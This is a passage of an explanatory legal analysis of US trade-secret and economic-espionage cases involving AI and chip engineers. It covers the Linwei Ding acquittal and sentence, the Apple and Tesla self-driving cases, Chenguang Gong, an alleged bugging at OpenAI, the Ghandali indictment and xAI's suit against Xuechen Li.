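Prosecutors offered Chhabria several ways around the gap, and these don't fit together well.

In May, Roland Chang argued that the uploads and the December download were "two separate instances of the same crime". If so, prosecutors needed to tell the jury that the download was a separate theft, and Chhabria said they had not. The dates in the indictment also weakened the prosecutors' argument, since every count ended in April, before the download.

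By June, prosecutor Molly Priedeman was describing Ding's actions as one continuing course of conduct, with the same secrets and the same goal throughout. That theory did not require prosecutors to prove a second theft, but Judge Chhabria thought the crime was over once Ding had the files.

Prosecutors could have made a stronger argument from the wording of the law. Section 1831 also covers copying a trade secret without permission and possessing one knowing it was stolen, and the indictment repeated that wording. Ding still had the files in December 2023, when even by Chhabria's account he hoped to make money from the government. A possession count that ran to the end of that year might have survived, though the defence could have replied that a thief always possesses what he has stolen. Fondo told the judge that prosecutors could have fixed the problem at trial "with a few sentences".

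Casey Boome answered that Ding had planned to work with state bodies all along, perhaps from as early as May 2022. This would solve the timing problem, but it conflicts with the known history of the business. In May 2022 Ding was only discussing a job at Rongshu. The supercomputer plan dates from after ChatGPT's release that November, so he could hardly have been looking for state partners for it in May.

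The ruling is harder to defend for the early months of 2023. By March, Ding was raising money for a Chinese AI supercomputer, and he was still uploading Google's documents in April. Jurors may infer a person's intent from his later actions. Boome said it would be "remarkable" to hold that no rational juror could do so here, but Chhabria called the inference "too great a leap".

The judge's argument seems stronger, because Ding's circumstances changed in between. Three private investment firms met him in April 2023, but none invested, and he left Rongshu at the end of that month. He may have sought state partners because private money was scarce. The prosecutors' inference would be much stronger if a pitch or message from that spring had named a government customer. They had such records of Ding's commercial plans, which is largely why the theft convictions survived.

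Chhabria's distinction between benefiting a government and making money from it is weaker. Any ordinary sale to a government does both, and section 1831 does not require an unselfish motive. In 2025 the judge had accepted that it was enough to allege an intention to provide services to government bodies. An appeals court could reject the distinction and still uphold the acquittal on the dates alone.

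### The sentence and the appeals

On 1 September 2026, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one year less a day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. The maximum was ten years on each of the seven theft counts. Ding must also pay about $189,000 in restitution, which is far less than Google's infrastructure cost and probably covers expenses such as the investigation.

Miller, who covers the case for the legal news service MLex, reported a fine of $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) put it at $25,000. The smaller figure is more likely to be right, because Miller was reporting on the sentencing directly and Business Today was drawing on another outlet's story. The two accounts otherwise agree on the sentence.

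Ding is appealing his conviction. The government can also appeal Chhabria's ruling, because a higher court could reverse it and restore the jury's verdict without a new trial. In August the Justice Department had not said whether it would appeal, and by October news reports mentioned only Ding's appeal.

### Sanctions after an acquittal

In October the State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities, a step that did not require the government to win an appeal. *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026) describes them as tied to Ding, and MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that they include his own company.

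The likely legal basis is the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022, which Congress passed to reach foreign companies that American courts cannot. The act covers foreign people and companies that knowingly engage in significant trade-secret theft or benefit from it, according to IIPLA's *U.S. Government Implements First Economic Sanctions Targeting Foreign Trade Secret Theft*. King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026) describes the act's first use, in February 2026, when the State Department sanctioned a Russian named Sergey Zelenyuk and two companies.

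Sanctions under that act would not contradict Chhabria's ruling, because the beneficiary of the theft can be a private business. They would not be evidence of a state role either. Officials base the decision on their own file, which can include classified material, and they do not have to prove their case beyond a reasonable doubt. A company can challenge the decision afterwards, but courts generally defer to the government on sanctions.

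It is unclear what most of the five did. No evidence at trial showed that Ding had passed the files to anyone. The State Department may have other information, or it may regard Ding's companies as participants in a theft he committed to get them started.

### Other cases in which courts weighed a state link

None of the closest comparisons involves an AI company, but each required a court to examine a tie to a foreign state.

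| Defendant | Tie to the state | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Xu Yanjun | Chinese intelligence officer who sought the technology himself | Convicted; 20 years |
| Ahmad Abouammo | Money and a watch from a Saudi crown prince's associate | Convicted as a Saudi agent |
| Walter Liew | Contracts to supply a state-owned group | Convicted; 15 years |
| Hao Zhang | Joint business with a state university | Convicted; 18 months |
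| Xiaoqing Zheng | Sought funding and partners in government bodies | Convicted of conspiracy; two years |
| Linwei Ding | Approached state bodies after the charged theft | Convicted by a jury, acquitted by the judge |
| Fujian Jinhua | Owned by the state | Acquitted |
| Pangang Group | Owned by the state | Charges dropped during the trial |

The link to a state was hardest to dispute in the Xu and Abouammo cases, because the evidence documented the state's side of the relationship. Xu worked for the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, and cultivated an engineer at the aircraft-engine maker GE Aviation. After the engineer began cooperating with the FBI, investigators could collect Xu's requests for technical information as he made them. An Ohio jury convicted Xu in 2021 of conspiring and attempting to commit economic espionage.

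Abouammo worked at Twitter and allegedly gave confidential information about Saudi dissidents to a close associate of Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman. In return he received an expensive watch and hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to the appeals court opinion in *Abouammo v. US* (US Supreme Court, 2026). Prosecutors did not have to prove that the information was a trade secret, because they charged him with acting as an unregistered agent of a foreign government. That crime requires an agreement to act under a foreign government's direction or control, and payments are good evidence of such an agreement.

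Abouammo's case reached the Supreme Court on the narrower question of where prosecutors could try him for falsifying records, and his conviction as a Saudi agent does not depend on the answer. The appeals court had allowed a trial either where he made the false document or where the investigation he was obstructing took place, according to the US Supreme Court's *Abouammo Appendix* (2025).

Zhang and Zheng, like Ding, were engineers with business plans of their own. Zhang worked for the American chipmaker Skyworks. He and a friend at another company, Avago, planned a business with Tianjin University to make radio filters for mobile phones, and took designs from their employers for it. A judge in California convicted Zhang of economic espionage in 2020 after a trial without a jury. The university is a state institution and was already a partner in the business, so the judge did not have to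 guess who would benefit from later sales pitches.

Zheng's case is the closest match to Ding's. Zheng was an engineer at GE Power who took turbine files while launching competing businesses in China. He sought money and partnerships from government bodies and universities, and fitted his plans to national industrial policy. On appeal, he argued that a conviction required a government to have coordinated the theft, and that he had wanted to benefit only himself. The appeals court in New York rejected both arguments in August 2024, according to Midpage's *United States v. Zheng* (2024).

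Two things probably explain why Zheng's conviction survived and Ding's did not. Zheng was approaching government bodies for the same venture he was taking GE's files for, whereas prosecutors had evidence of such approaches by Ding only from after he took Google's files. The charges also differed. The jury convicted Zheng of conspiracy, which lasts as long as the agreement to commit the crime, so evidence from any part of that period can help prove the agreement's purpose. The jury acquitted him or failed to agree on several other counts.

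Prosecutors also charged Liew with conspiracy, according to Midpage's *United States v. Liew*. They did not charge Ding with conspiracy, which would have been difficult to prove. They would have had to show that someone had agreed to the theft with him, and they had no evidence that anyone in China knew what was in his account.

State ownership of the company receiving the technology has proved to be weak evidence. It can make the company a "foreign instrumentality", which establishes who would benefit, but prosecutors must still prove that someone at the company knowingly took part in a theft. According to the Daily Journal's *Chinese chipmaker acquitted of economic espionage*, a judge sitting without a jury acquitted the chipmaker Fujian Jinhua of all charges, including economic espionage and conspiracy, but gave no substantive reasons in writing.

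The Pangang prosecution, over DuPont's process for making white pigment, was the first to charge a Chinese state-owned enterprise with economic espionage. It took 14 years to reach a jury. Pangang spent years disputing whether prosecutors had properly delivered the summons, which helped bring about a change in the federal rules in 2016, according to Sidley. The company then claimed foreign states' immunity from prosecution.

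An appeals court rejected that claim in 2021, ruling that the companies were not part of the state under the immunity law because the Chinese government did not directly own a majority of them. The espionage law has a looser test that includes state control and sponsorship, so prosecutors could still argue that the same companies were state bodies.

The Justice Department dropped the case before a verdict, a few days into a trial due to last a month, according to Law360's *DOJ Drops Trade Secrets Case Against DuPont Rival Mid-Trial*. Sidley's lawyers pointed to the difficulty of proving conduct that had taken place across borders decades earlier.

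## Guilty pleas, fugitives and settlements: the self-driving car engineers and a defence researcher

Unlike most engineers accused of taking AI code, Ding went to trial. An earlier wave of cases concerned self-driving cars, which need AI to recognise what is on the road and decide how to steer. US prosecutors charged three engineers from Apple's car project with theft of trade secrets, and Tesla sued a fourth engineer over the source code for Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. One of the Apple engineers pleaded guilty, another pleaded not guilty, and the third flew to China. Tesla settled its lawsuit.

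A fifth engineer, Chenguang Gong, took designs for missile-detecting sensors, which are not AI. The case is included because Gong had spent years seeking money from Chinese government programmes, which none of the car engineers is known to have done.

### Apple's car project

Apple kept the project secret from most of its staff but trusted all three engineers with it. In April 2018, about 5,000 of Apple's more than 135,000 full-time employees were allowed to know about the project, and about 2,700 could open at least one of the project's confidential databases.

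Xiaolang Zhang designed and tested circuit boards that analysed data from the car's sensors. He spent April 2018 on leave after the birth of his child. On April 30th he told his supervisor he was resigning to be near his sick mother in China. Later in the meeting he said he was going to work for Xpeng, a Chinese electric-car company whose American unit is called XMotors. The supervisor found him evasive and called security staff, who took his devices and cut off his access.

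Apple then reviewed Zhang's activity. According to FBI agent Eric Proudfoot's *Criminal Complaint* (2018), one database held 3,390 rows of his activity from the previous weekend, compared with 1,484 for the nine months up to March. Cameras had also recorded him leaving the project's labs on the Saturday night with a large box.

Zhang at first denied having been there. He then admitted copying files to his wife's laptop and taking two circuit boards and a server, and he fetched all of it in less than an hour. One folder on the laptop held about 40 gigabytes. Apple's forensic staff considered roughly 60 percent of the laptop's data "highly problematic", which is probably the source of the 24-gigabyte figure in *Engineer admits stealing Apple Car trade secrets before trying to flee* (Alice Hearing, 2022).

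FBI agents arrested Zhang at San Jose airport on 7 July 2018, after he had passed through security for a flight to China. He had a return ticket, although Collision Repair's *AV Espionage* and other reports describe a one-way trip. The charge covered one file from the laptop, a 25-page set of circuit-board drawings, according to *Former Apple Employee Indicted On Theft Of Trade Secrets* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, 2018).

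He pleaded guilty in August 2022. In February 2024 Judge Edward Davila sentenced him to 120 days in prison, three years of supervised release and $146,984 in restitution (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Criminal Minutes*, 2024). Davila ordered him to report to prison that June. If he did, he finished the term by about October 2024 and remains under supervision until late 2027.

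Jizhong Chen, an electrical engineer, joined Apple in 2018. Fortune (2019), citing the FBI's complaint, reported that he was one of 1,200 "core" employees with full access to the self-driving car project's information. According to the South China Morning Post, a colleague saw him taking photographs with a wide-angle lens inside a secure work area on 11 January 2019 and reported him.

Chen let Apple's security staff search his personal computer. They found about a hundred photographs and more than 2,000 confidential files, including manuals and schematics, according to NBC Bay Area and the Los Angeles Times' *Second Apple worker charged with stealing robocar data for Chinese firm* (2019). He had backed up his entire work computer to a personal hard drive, according to the complaint as quoted in Digital Guardian's *Second Engineer Accused of Stealing Autonomous Car Trade Secrets from Apple*.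 A backup is less selective than what Zhang did, and people make backups for innocent reasons, but Apple's policy forbade this one. Chen also hadn't mentioned that he had applied for a job with a Chinese competitor.

FBI agents arrested him a day before he was due to fly to China, according to *Chinese engineer charged in theft of Apple car secrets* (2019). He pleaded not guilty. The case was still pending five years later, according to NTD's *Chinese-Born Ex-Apple Engineer Sentenced to 4 Months for Stealing Trade Secrets* (2024), and no verdict or plea deal appears to have become public since.

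Weibao Wang's alleged theft was the largest of the three and the most closely related to AI. He joined as a software engineer in March 2016 and worked on algorithms to label real-world objects faster, so that a driving system can learn to recognise them. The Justice Department's indictment charges him with taking six sets of trade secrets, including the project's entire source code and the software that plans the car's movements.

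In November 2017 Wang accepted a job with the American subsidiary of a Chinese company that was developing self-driving cars. The indictment does not name it. He stayed at Apple for almost five more months, resigned in April 2018 and did not say where he was going. (The U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Former Apple Employee Charged With Theft Of Trade Secrets* puts his access at over two and a half years by the time he took the new job. The dates in the indictment give about 20 months.)

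In May, Apple staff reviewing database logs noticed that Wang had opened large amounts of sensitive material in his last days at the company. Apple was also investigating Zhang that month, so one inquiry may have led to the other, though the indictment does not connect them.

Agents searched Wang's home on 27 June 2018. He told them he had no plans to travel, but bought a one-way ticket to Guangzhou at 8:34 that evening and flew out just before midnight. On his devices the agents found the complete source code as it stood around the time he left Apple. But prosecutors date the theft of the code to 11 August 2016, five months after he joined. He may have taken a copy early and kept updating it, which would explain the difference, but this is a guess.

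A grand jury indicted Wang in April 2023, almost five years after he left for China. He was still there in February 2024, according to NTD. The United States has no extradition treaty with China, so he may never stand trial.

### Tesla's suit over Autopilot

Guangzhi Cao worked on Autopilot at Tesla for two years before joining XMotors in January 2019. Pandaily's *Tesla Settles Two-year IP Dispute with Former Engineer Cao Guangzhi* reports that Tesla accused him of uploading some 300,000 files and directories, not just code, to his personal iCloud account before he left. Tesla sued him later in 2019 for misappropriating trade secrets, breaking his contract and breaching his duty of loyalty. Because this was a private lawsuit, prosecutors did not have to prove anything and Cao was not facing prison.

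Tesla and Cao settled in April 2021, according to a court filing reported in Business Insurance's *Tesla, ex-engineer settle lawsuit over Autopilot source code*. Cao had left Xpeng by the time of the settlement. He admitted copying the source code to his own account, apologised, and made a token payment, according to Ren's article in the South China Morning Post, *Tesla drops lawsuit against former engineer, ending theft allegations*. The other terms are confidential.

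Cao admitted copying the code, but his admission does not establish whether it reached XMotors. XMotors said Tesla had shown no credible evidence that XMotors ever possessed any Tesla information from Cao. Tesla did look for such evidence. InsideEVs' *Comparison Of Source Codes Proves Xpeng Didn't Use Tesla IP* argues that Tesla would have sued XMotors if a comparison of the two companies' code had found a match.

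That argument somewhat favours XMotors, but "proves" is too strong. Companies also drop lawsuits because they are slow and expensive, and the public account of the comparison comes from the company it cleared. Cao could also have used what he remembered of Tesla's methods without producing matching code, and a comparison of source code might not detect that.

### Chenguang Gong and the missing drives

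Gong joined a research company in Malibu, near Los Angeles, on 30 January 2023 to manage the design of chips for infrared sensors. The court papers do not name the company, but a representative confirmed that it was HRL Laboratories, according to California Insider's *Chinese American Pleads Guilty to Stealing US Missile-Detection Technology for China*. The sensors were for satellites that detect missile launches and for aircraft that have to evade heat-seeking missiles. Because Gong was a manager, HRL gave him access to all the files in its sensor laboratory's data repository.

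Two months later he began copying it. In *Criminal Complaint*, the FBI agent Igor Neyman (2024) wrote that Gong had moved more than 3,600 files to three personal storage devices on 16 days between 30 March and 25 April. Gong had accepted a job with an American competitor by 5 April. He gave notice on 14 April, telling HRL that he wasn't doing well enough, although his supervisors thought he had performed well.

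On 26 April security staff searched Gong's office and found one of the devices, a flash drive. In an interview, he first said that he had copied nothing, then that he had copied three documents, then that he had copied only public ones, and finally that he had been curious and wanted to read the files at home. HRL fired him. He started at the competitor on 1 May, and it fired him around 10 May after hearing from HRL.

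The other two devices were hard drives holding about 1,700 of the files. FBI agents did not find the drives when they searched his home on 8 May, and Neyman wrote nine months later that nobody knew where they were.

Some of the files were chip designs that Gong couldn't open. They needed specialised software with licences costing over $100,000, and he admitted not having it. He may have meant the files for someone who did, or he may have taken whatever he could from every job, since his devices also held thousands of documents from four earlier employers. Neither explanation is innocent, but the first would need evidence of a recipient, and nobody has produced any.

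He pleaded guilty in July 2025 to one count of theft of trade secrets. In November, Judge John Walter sentenced him to 46 months in prison and ordered him to pay a $100,000 fine and $77,408 in restitution, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Central District of California (*Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison*).

### How long the copying went unnoticed

| Engineer | What led the employer to look | Earliest dated copying | Time to discovery |
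|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang | An evasive resignation meeting | 28 April 2018 | Three or four days |
| Chen (alleged) | A colleague's report | Photographs on 11 January 2019; backup undated | Photographs, probably days; backup, at most about seven months |
| Wang (alleged) | A log review after he had left | 11 August 2016 | About 21 months |
| Cao | Unclear | Before he left Tesla, by January 2019 | Unclear |
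| Gong | Network activity, apparently checked after he resigned | 30 March 2023 | At most 27 days |

The short detection times are weaker evidence of effective monitoring than they look. Zhang resigned two days after the big download and Gong about two weeks after his first one, and in both cases the employer seems to have checked the records because the engineer was leaving. Zhang also said that he had taken the circuit boards and server before his leave began, which would mean that Apple did not notice the missing hardware for at least a month.

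Wang's alleged copying in August 2016 is the exception, because he stayed at Apple afterwards. If prosecutors have the date right, Apple took longer to notice it than Google took with Ding. Even then, in May 2018, Apple noticed only his activity from his last days there, and the indictment does not say that anyone at Apple knew about the older copy before agents searched his home.

### Why one plea brought 120 days and another 46 months

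Zhang and Gong each pleaded guilty to one count of the same crime, which carries a ten-year maximum. Gong's sentence was nearly twelve times as long as Zhang's. Ding's sentence, one day short of a year, falls between the two, even though a jury convicted him on seven theft counts.

Part of the difference is that Zhang helped the government. Davila granted a prosecution motion under section 5K1.1 of the federal sentencing guidelines, which rewards defendants for substantial assistance in investigating or prosecuting someone else. Davila also granted a variance, a further departure from the range the guidelines recommend. The sentence was more lenient than the year prosecutors had requested, according to AppleInsider's *Stealing Apple trade secrets can get you 120 days in prison*.

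The rest of the difference between Zhang's and Gong's sentences probably comes from what each man took and what became of it. Sentencing guidelines for theft depend largely on the size of the loss, and HRL valued its secrets, which were also military, at hundreds of millions of dollars. Zhang had returned the laptop and hardware within two days of resigning, but Gong told the FBI that he had no Western Digital drives, even though his own laptop had logged them.

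Zhang owed almost twice as much restitution as Gong, presumably because the payments reflect costs the employers could document rather than the value of the secrets.

In arguing for a long sentence, prosecutors also called the theft from HRL the culmination of a long pattern of stealing American technology to benefit China's military.

### A Chinese employer, or a Chinese government?

Most of the evidence for that pattern comes from Gong's own email. Between about 2014 and 2022 he applied repeatedly to Chinese talent plans and related competitions, usually proposing to make fast analogue-to-digital converters, chips that turn radar and other signals into numbers. One of his employers made similar chips. In 2014 he sent the proposal to a military and civilian research institute of China Electronics Technology Group Corporation. He stressed the military uses and presented American export controls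 on such chips as a strength of his plan.

Organisers subsidised two trips Gong made to China in 2019. After the second, he complained to a recruiter that he "took a risk" by coming because he worked for an American military contractor, and that he had hoped to do something for China's military chips. In 2020 he reached the later rounds of a competition in Hangzhou, which may have entitled him to a prize of about $2,800. His video for the competition showed the model number of a sensor made by that contractor, which he had since left.

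This puts Gong in the fourth grade of state link, an offer to the state, and the evidence is better than in most cases because he named the military benefit himself. He doesn't reach the second grade because subsidised travel and a small prize don't amount to a contract, and no evidence has emerged that he was accepted into a talent plan.

But all of that concerns earlier employers' technology. The last application Neyman describes dates from March 2022, ten months before HRL hired Gong, and when Gong left HRL he went to an American company. No public evidence connects the 3,600 files to anyone in China. Ding approached state bodies too late for that to prove his intent. Gong's approaches came too early to be much evidence about the HRL files, though they show he had been willing to make such offers before. Prosecutors charged him only with theft of trade secrets and saved their argument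 about the Chinese military for the sentencing memorandum. At sentencing a judge can weigh conduct that prosecutors have not proved beyond a reasonable doubt. The announcement of the sentence does not say whether Walter accepted their argument.

The four car engineers' only known link to China's government is that a Chinese company employed them or might have employed them. This is the fifth and loosest grade of link. Zhang and Cao went to Xpeng, and Wang went to a subsidiary of the unnamed company. Chen barely meets this grade because he had only applied for a job.

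### What the pleas leave out

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Criminal Minutes* (2022) show that the court sealed Zhang's plea agreement, so the public cannot read even the facts that the two sides agreed on. His conviction establishes that he stole one 25-page document. The figure of 40 gigabytes comes from an FBI affidavit that no defence lawyer challenged in front of a jury. The forfeiture order raises an unanswered question, because the items seized from him included confidential papers from the chip company Marvell. It is also not public whom he helped the government investigate, and it would be unfair to assume that it was Xpeng.

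A guilty plea also spares the employer cross-examination about the defences that FBI agents list in these complaints. HRL trained staff not to connect personal devices to their work laptops, but Gong connected three. A defence lawyer would have asked why the laptop accepted them and why HRL did not stop him sooner during 16 days of copying. Apple might have had to explain how an engineer on leave could enter its labs on a Saturday night and carry out a box.

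The engineers' new employers have had even less to answer for. Xpeng denied any connection with Zhang's theft, according to Collision Repair, and neither that case nor Tesla's required it to defend the denial in court. The most specific evidence that stolen files were in use at a new employer is in the Wang indictment. According to the indictment, most of the charged files were last opened while Wang was working for the Chinese company's subsidiary. Prosecutors have not charged that company, and Wang, who could explain what he was doing with the files, is in China.

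## Accusations not yet tested in court: OpenAI, Google's phone chips and xAI

Zhang and Gong pleaded guilty, which settled at least a few facts. Very little is settled in three newer cases, and most of what the public knows about them comes from the accusers. In October 2026 FBI agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, on a charge of bugging an executive conference room. Earlier that year prosecutors charged three engineers with taking phone-chip secrets from Google and other companies, and alleged that some of the material went to Iran. In 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued an engineer who was leaving for OpenAI.

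### The recorder behind the television

Alfozan joined OpenAI's product team in July 2025. The conference room was for leadership meetings and for briefings with government officials and business partners. Only executives and their assistants could reserve it, as Gioino (2026) reported in *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot*, the fullest press account of the FBI's affidavit.

According to the complaint, Alfozan's preparations included asking one of OpenAI's internal AI tools, between 17 August and 16 September, about room sizes, where executives met and where outside partners usually met the company. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device in San Francisco* (2026) takes those dates from the BBC. In the last week of September, someone used a chatbot account linked to Alfozan's wife to ask for help building and hiding a recorder. The FBI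 connects the account to him because it shared identifiers with his own. Prosecutors have not charged his wife.

Some of the prompts, dated 27 and 28 September, allegedly contained a hardware identifier unique to the device that OpenAI found on 30 September. If a defence expert can't refute that match, it is probably the best evidence in the complaint, because it ties the account to the device before OpenAI knew the device existed, though it doesn't show who typed the prompts.

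OpenAI believes the device was installed on 28 September. The room had no camera at the time, but cameras elsewhere in the offices showed Alfozan near it on ten days that month, including for more than four hours on the afternoon of the 28th. Two days later, staff found the recorder plugged into the back of the television and wrapped in toilet paper, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). It is unclear why they looked there. OpenAI said it used its own AI models to trace where the device came from, and it referred the matter to the FBI.

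A camera installed in the room by 5 October filmed Alfozan looking behind the television that afternoon. The same day he left a bag in a printer room. Security staff opened it and found his wallet, his identity card and a second recording board of the same make. They removed the board. He collected the bag the next day and then sent OpenAI a list of things he said were missing, including a credit card, headphones and about $500 in cash. The recording board was not on the list. Prosecutors will presumably argue that an innocent owner would have asked for it. But if the cash and headphones did disappear, the defence can argue that someone else may have handled the bag.

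Agents arrested Alfozan on 9 October. He did not enter a plea at his first court appearance four days later, according to ABC News' *OpenAI employee accused of planting a bug* (2026). His lawyer at the time, William Pernik, called the allegations "wholly out of character" and asked the public to withhold judgment.

Nobody has shown that the recorder captured a conversation. OpenAI copied the device's memory card, but no one could recover or decrypt any files. Gioino noticed that the Justice Department describes the contents as encrypted, while the FBI agent wrote only that they "may have been". The charge covers "endeavoring to use" a device to intercept speech, even if the attempt fails, and prosecutors don't have to prove that anyone in the room discussed a trade secret. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a $250,000 fine.

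### What agents found later

OpenAI said in October that it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. The later allegations are about speech and ordinary documents, which that statement does not cover.

Prosecutors told the court in November that they had found hundreds of audio files on his personal computer. Dozens were recordings of meetings or conversations at OpenAI during September, many of them about "what may be trade secrets", according to the CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Saudi National Charged In OpenAI Bugging To Be Released* (2026). Prosecutors also allege that he uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones, according to Moon's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (2026).

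These allegations look more like the theft cases than the original charge did, though a lot depends on whether Alfozan took part in the conversations. Federal wiretap law generally lets people record conversations they are in, but California law is stricter, and an employer can forbid recording. An engineer who records his own team's meetings may therefore be breaking state law and company rules without intercepting other people's conversations. It would be much worse for Alfozan if he recorded meetings he had no right to attend.

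OpenAI found the device about two days after its alleged installation, faster than any other employer in these cases. But if Alfozan was already recording in early September, OpenAI missed it for weeks, until the investigation of the device revealed the recordings.

His questions to the internal tool gave OpenAI an earlier chance to notice something. Gioino asked OpenAI whether it had known about the questions before it found the recorder, and had received no reply when the article came out. An alert for such questions would be hard to design, because employees look for meeting rooms all day and a question about room capacity is suspicious mainly to someone who already knows about the recorder.

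### Is Saudi Arabia behind it?

The complaint does not allege that any government was involved, but officials spoke as if one might be when the Justice Department announced the arrest. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, promised to protect American intellectual property from "foreign threats", and FBI Director Kash Patel called protecting such technology one of the bureau's highest counterintelligence priorities, though neither said that Saudi Arabia had sent Alfozan.

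In an 18 October memo asking the court to keep him in jail, prosecutors wrote that he had "what appears to be considerable support from a foreign government", as quoted in ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly* (2026), an Associated Press story. They said he might have wanted to improve his own business prospects, help a foreign government, or both, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026).

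According to the memo, an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family had repeatedly tried to recruit Alfozan for an AI venture in the kingdom. One message read "Saudi needs you more then the US!", and Alfozan answered "100" (Goudsward and Soni, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI employee accused of planting device appears to have Saudi backing*). He also told the royal that he would not leave OpenAI until his stock had vested.

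He was weighing a job offer and putting his pay first, which fits the theory that he wanted to enrich himself at least as well as the theory that he was working for the Saudi government. He was also open about his interest in Saudi technology. In a podcast interview in September, he described visiting the country three or four times a year and advising start-ups there. He said that meeting Mohammed bin Salman in Silicon Valley in 2016 had persuaded him to learn at a top technology company and then take his skills home. A prosecutor could read that as a motive, but many people who work abroad have the same plan.

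The second kind of evidence dates from after the arrest. A Saudi military official paid for one-way tickets on which the engineer's wife and young son left the country the next day. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles then offered to cover the engineer's entire bond. Magistrate Judge Alex Tse asked whether the offer would still stand if the bond were $10 million and said it "seems like a blank check", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*.

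Consulates help citizens in jail, but an offer without a limit is unusual. The offer suggests that Alfozan mattered to Saudi officials by mid-October, but it is poor evidence of what they knew in September. Similarly, Ding's approaches to state bodies could not prove what he had intended months earlier.

The family's travel plans are also in dispute. Alfozan had one-way tickets to Riyadh for 12 October, and prosecutors said he was days from absconding. His lawyers said he had bought the tickets more than two weeks before the alleged installation, for a parental leave of about two months, and had an interview for American citizenship in November. But his wife told investigators that she and their son were moving permanently and that he would eventually join them. (The Jerusalem Post reports that the Saudi government booked both the original flights and the replacements. The Associated Press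 reports that Alfozan bought the originals and the Saudi side paid for the replacements. The AP account is more likely to be right, since it draws on both sides' filings.) The early purchase makes it less likely that he booked the trip to escape the consequences of the bug, but he could still have bought the tickets after he first asked about meeting rooms.

Judge Tse kept Alfozan in jail on 19 October as a flight risk but allowed his release five weeks later. A defence motion had said that prosecutors admitted finding "no new evidence" that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that the motion wrongly assumed their investigation was over, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," Tse said at the hearing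 on 24 November.

The words "right now" matter because Tse was describing what prosecutors could show that day, and a bail hearing is about whether the defendant will come back to court. He set bond at $1 million. AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026) reports that Alfozan had to put up half and that three old friends guaranteed the rest. Alfozan must wear an ankle monitor and stay in Northern California. In late November he still faced only the interception charge.

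The Twitter case shows what prosecutors charge when they have more evidence. They charged Ahmad Abouammo and two other men as Saudi agents, according to the Department of Justice's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*, and could point to recipients and payments. In Alfozan's case, prosecutors have not publicly identified any recipients, payments or requests for recordings.

The royal's job offers are the closest match to the second grade of state link, recruitment by the state. But nobody alleges that Alfozan accepted one, and a member of a very large ruling family does not necessarily speak for the government. Prosecutors have so far stated their suspicion of a state link in writing but have not included it in a charge.

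### Google's phone chips and the trip to Iran

In the Google case, the alleged destination is clearer, but the recipient is still unclear. On 19 February 2026 the Justice Department announced the indictment and arrest of Samaneh Ghandali, her husband Mohammadjavad Khosravi and her sister Soroor Ghandali, all of San Jose. The sisters had worked at Google, and Khosravi worked for another maker of mobile processors. The material they are accused of taking included trade secrets about processor security and cryptography. The Google material concerned the Tensor chips in its Pixel phones, not the data-centre TPUs in the Ding case.

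According to the indictment, Samaneh Ghandali sent hundreds of Google files to a messaging platform, into channels that carried the three defendants' first names. Her sister allegedly sent files there too. Copies then reached the defendants' personal devices and the work computers that two of them had from other employers. This differs from Ding's use of a private cloud folder because Google could not monitor another company's laptop, and that company had little reason to look for Google's files.

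Google's security systems flagged Samaneh Ghandali's activity, and the company cut off her access in August 2023. She signed a statement that she had not shared Google's confidential information, similar to one the company took from Ding four months later. Prosecutors allege that she and Khosravi then spent months photographing screens that showed confidential material from Google and from Khosravi's employer. The night before the couple flew to Iran that December, she allegedly took about two dozen pictures of Khosravi's work screen. A device linked to her opened them in Iran.

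So the alleged copying continued for about four months after Google noticed the first part of it. By then Google could do little with its own systems, because cutting off an account doesn't erase what is already on a private device. Data loss prevention software also can't detect someone photographing a screen, since no file is transferred.

The defendants are charged with conspiracy, theft of trade secrets and obstruction of justice. The obstruction count carries up to 20 years in prison, twice the maximum for each theft count. They first appeared in court on the day of their arrest. Prosecutors did not charge them with economic espionage, and the announcement of the charges named no Iranian official or agency as a recipient. Opening a photograph on a device in Iran doesn't show that anyone in the Iranian government wanted the material.

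### xAI's suit against Xuechen Li

xAI accused Xuechen Li, an early engineer who worked on its chatbot Grok, of taking confidential files, but no one alleges that a foreign state was involved. In its complaint, filed in a California federal court in August 2025, xAI said that Li accepted a job at OpenAI, sold about $7 million of xAI stock and copied the files from his work laptop to a personal system shortly before he resigned in July. It also accused him of renaming files and deleting records to hide the copying. xAI confronted him within about three weeks and said he admitted in writing, with his lawyer present, that he had taken files.

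A written admission would be strong evidence, but this description of it comes from the plaintiff. Even if he did admit to copying files, that would not prove which of them were trade secrets or whether he used any.

Judge Rita Lin granted xAI a temporary restraining order in early September 2025. It required Li to hand over devices and account access, and it restricted his dealings with OpenAI over generative AI until xAI had its material back. A judge grants such an order on the basis of risk, when the plaintiff seems likely enough to win, and the possible harm serious enough, that waiting would be unsafe.

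xAI then sued OpenAI itself, accusing it of poaching staff to get at xAI's secrets. That went worse. In February 2026 Lin dismissed the complaint, with permission to amend it, because xAI had described what its former employees did but not any misconduct by OpenAI. Prosecutors have the same difficulty when they try to connect a thief to a government. Hiring someone who took files is not evidence of having requested them.

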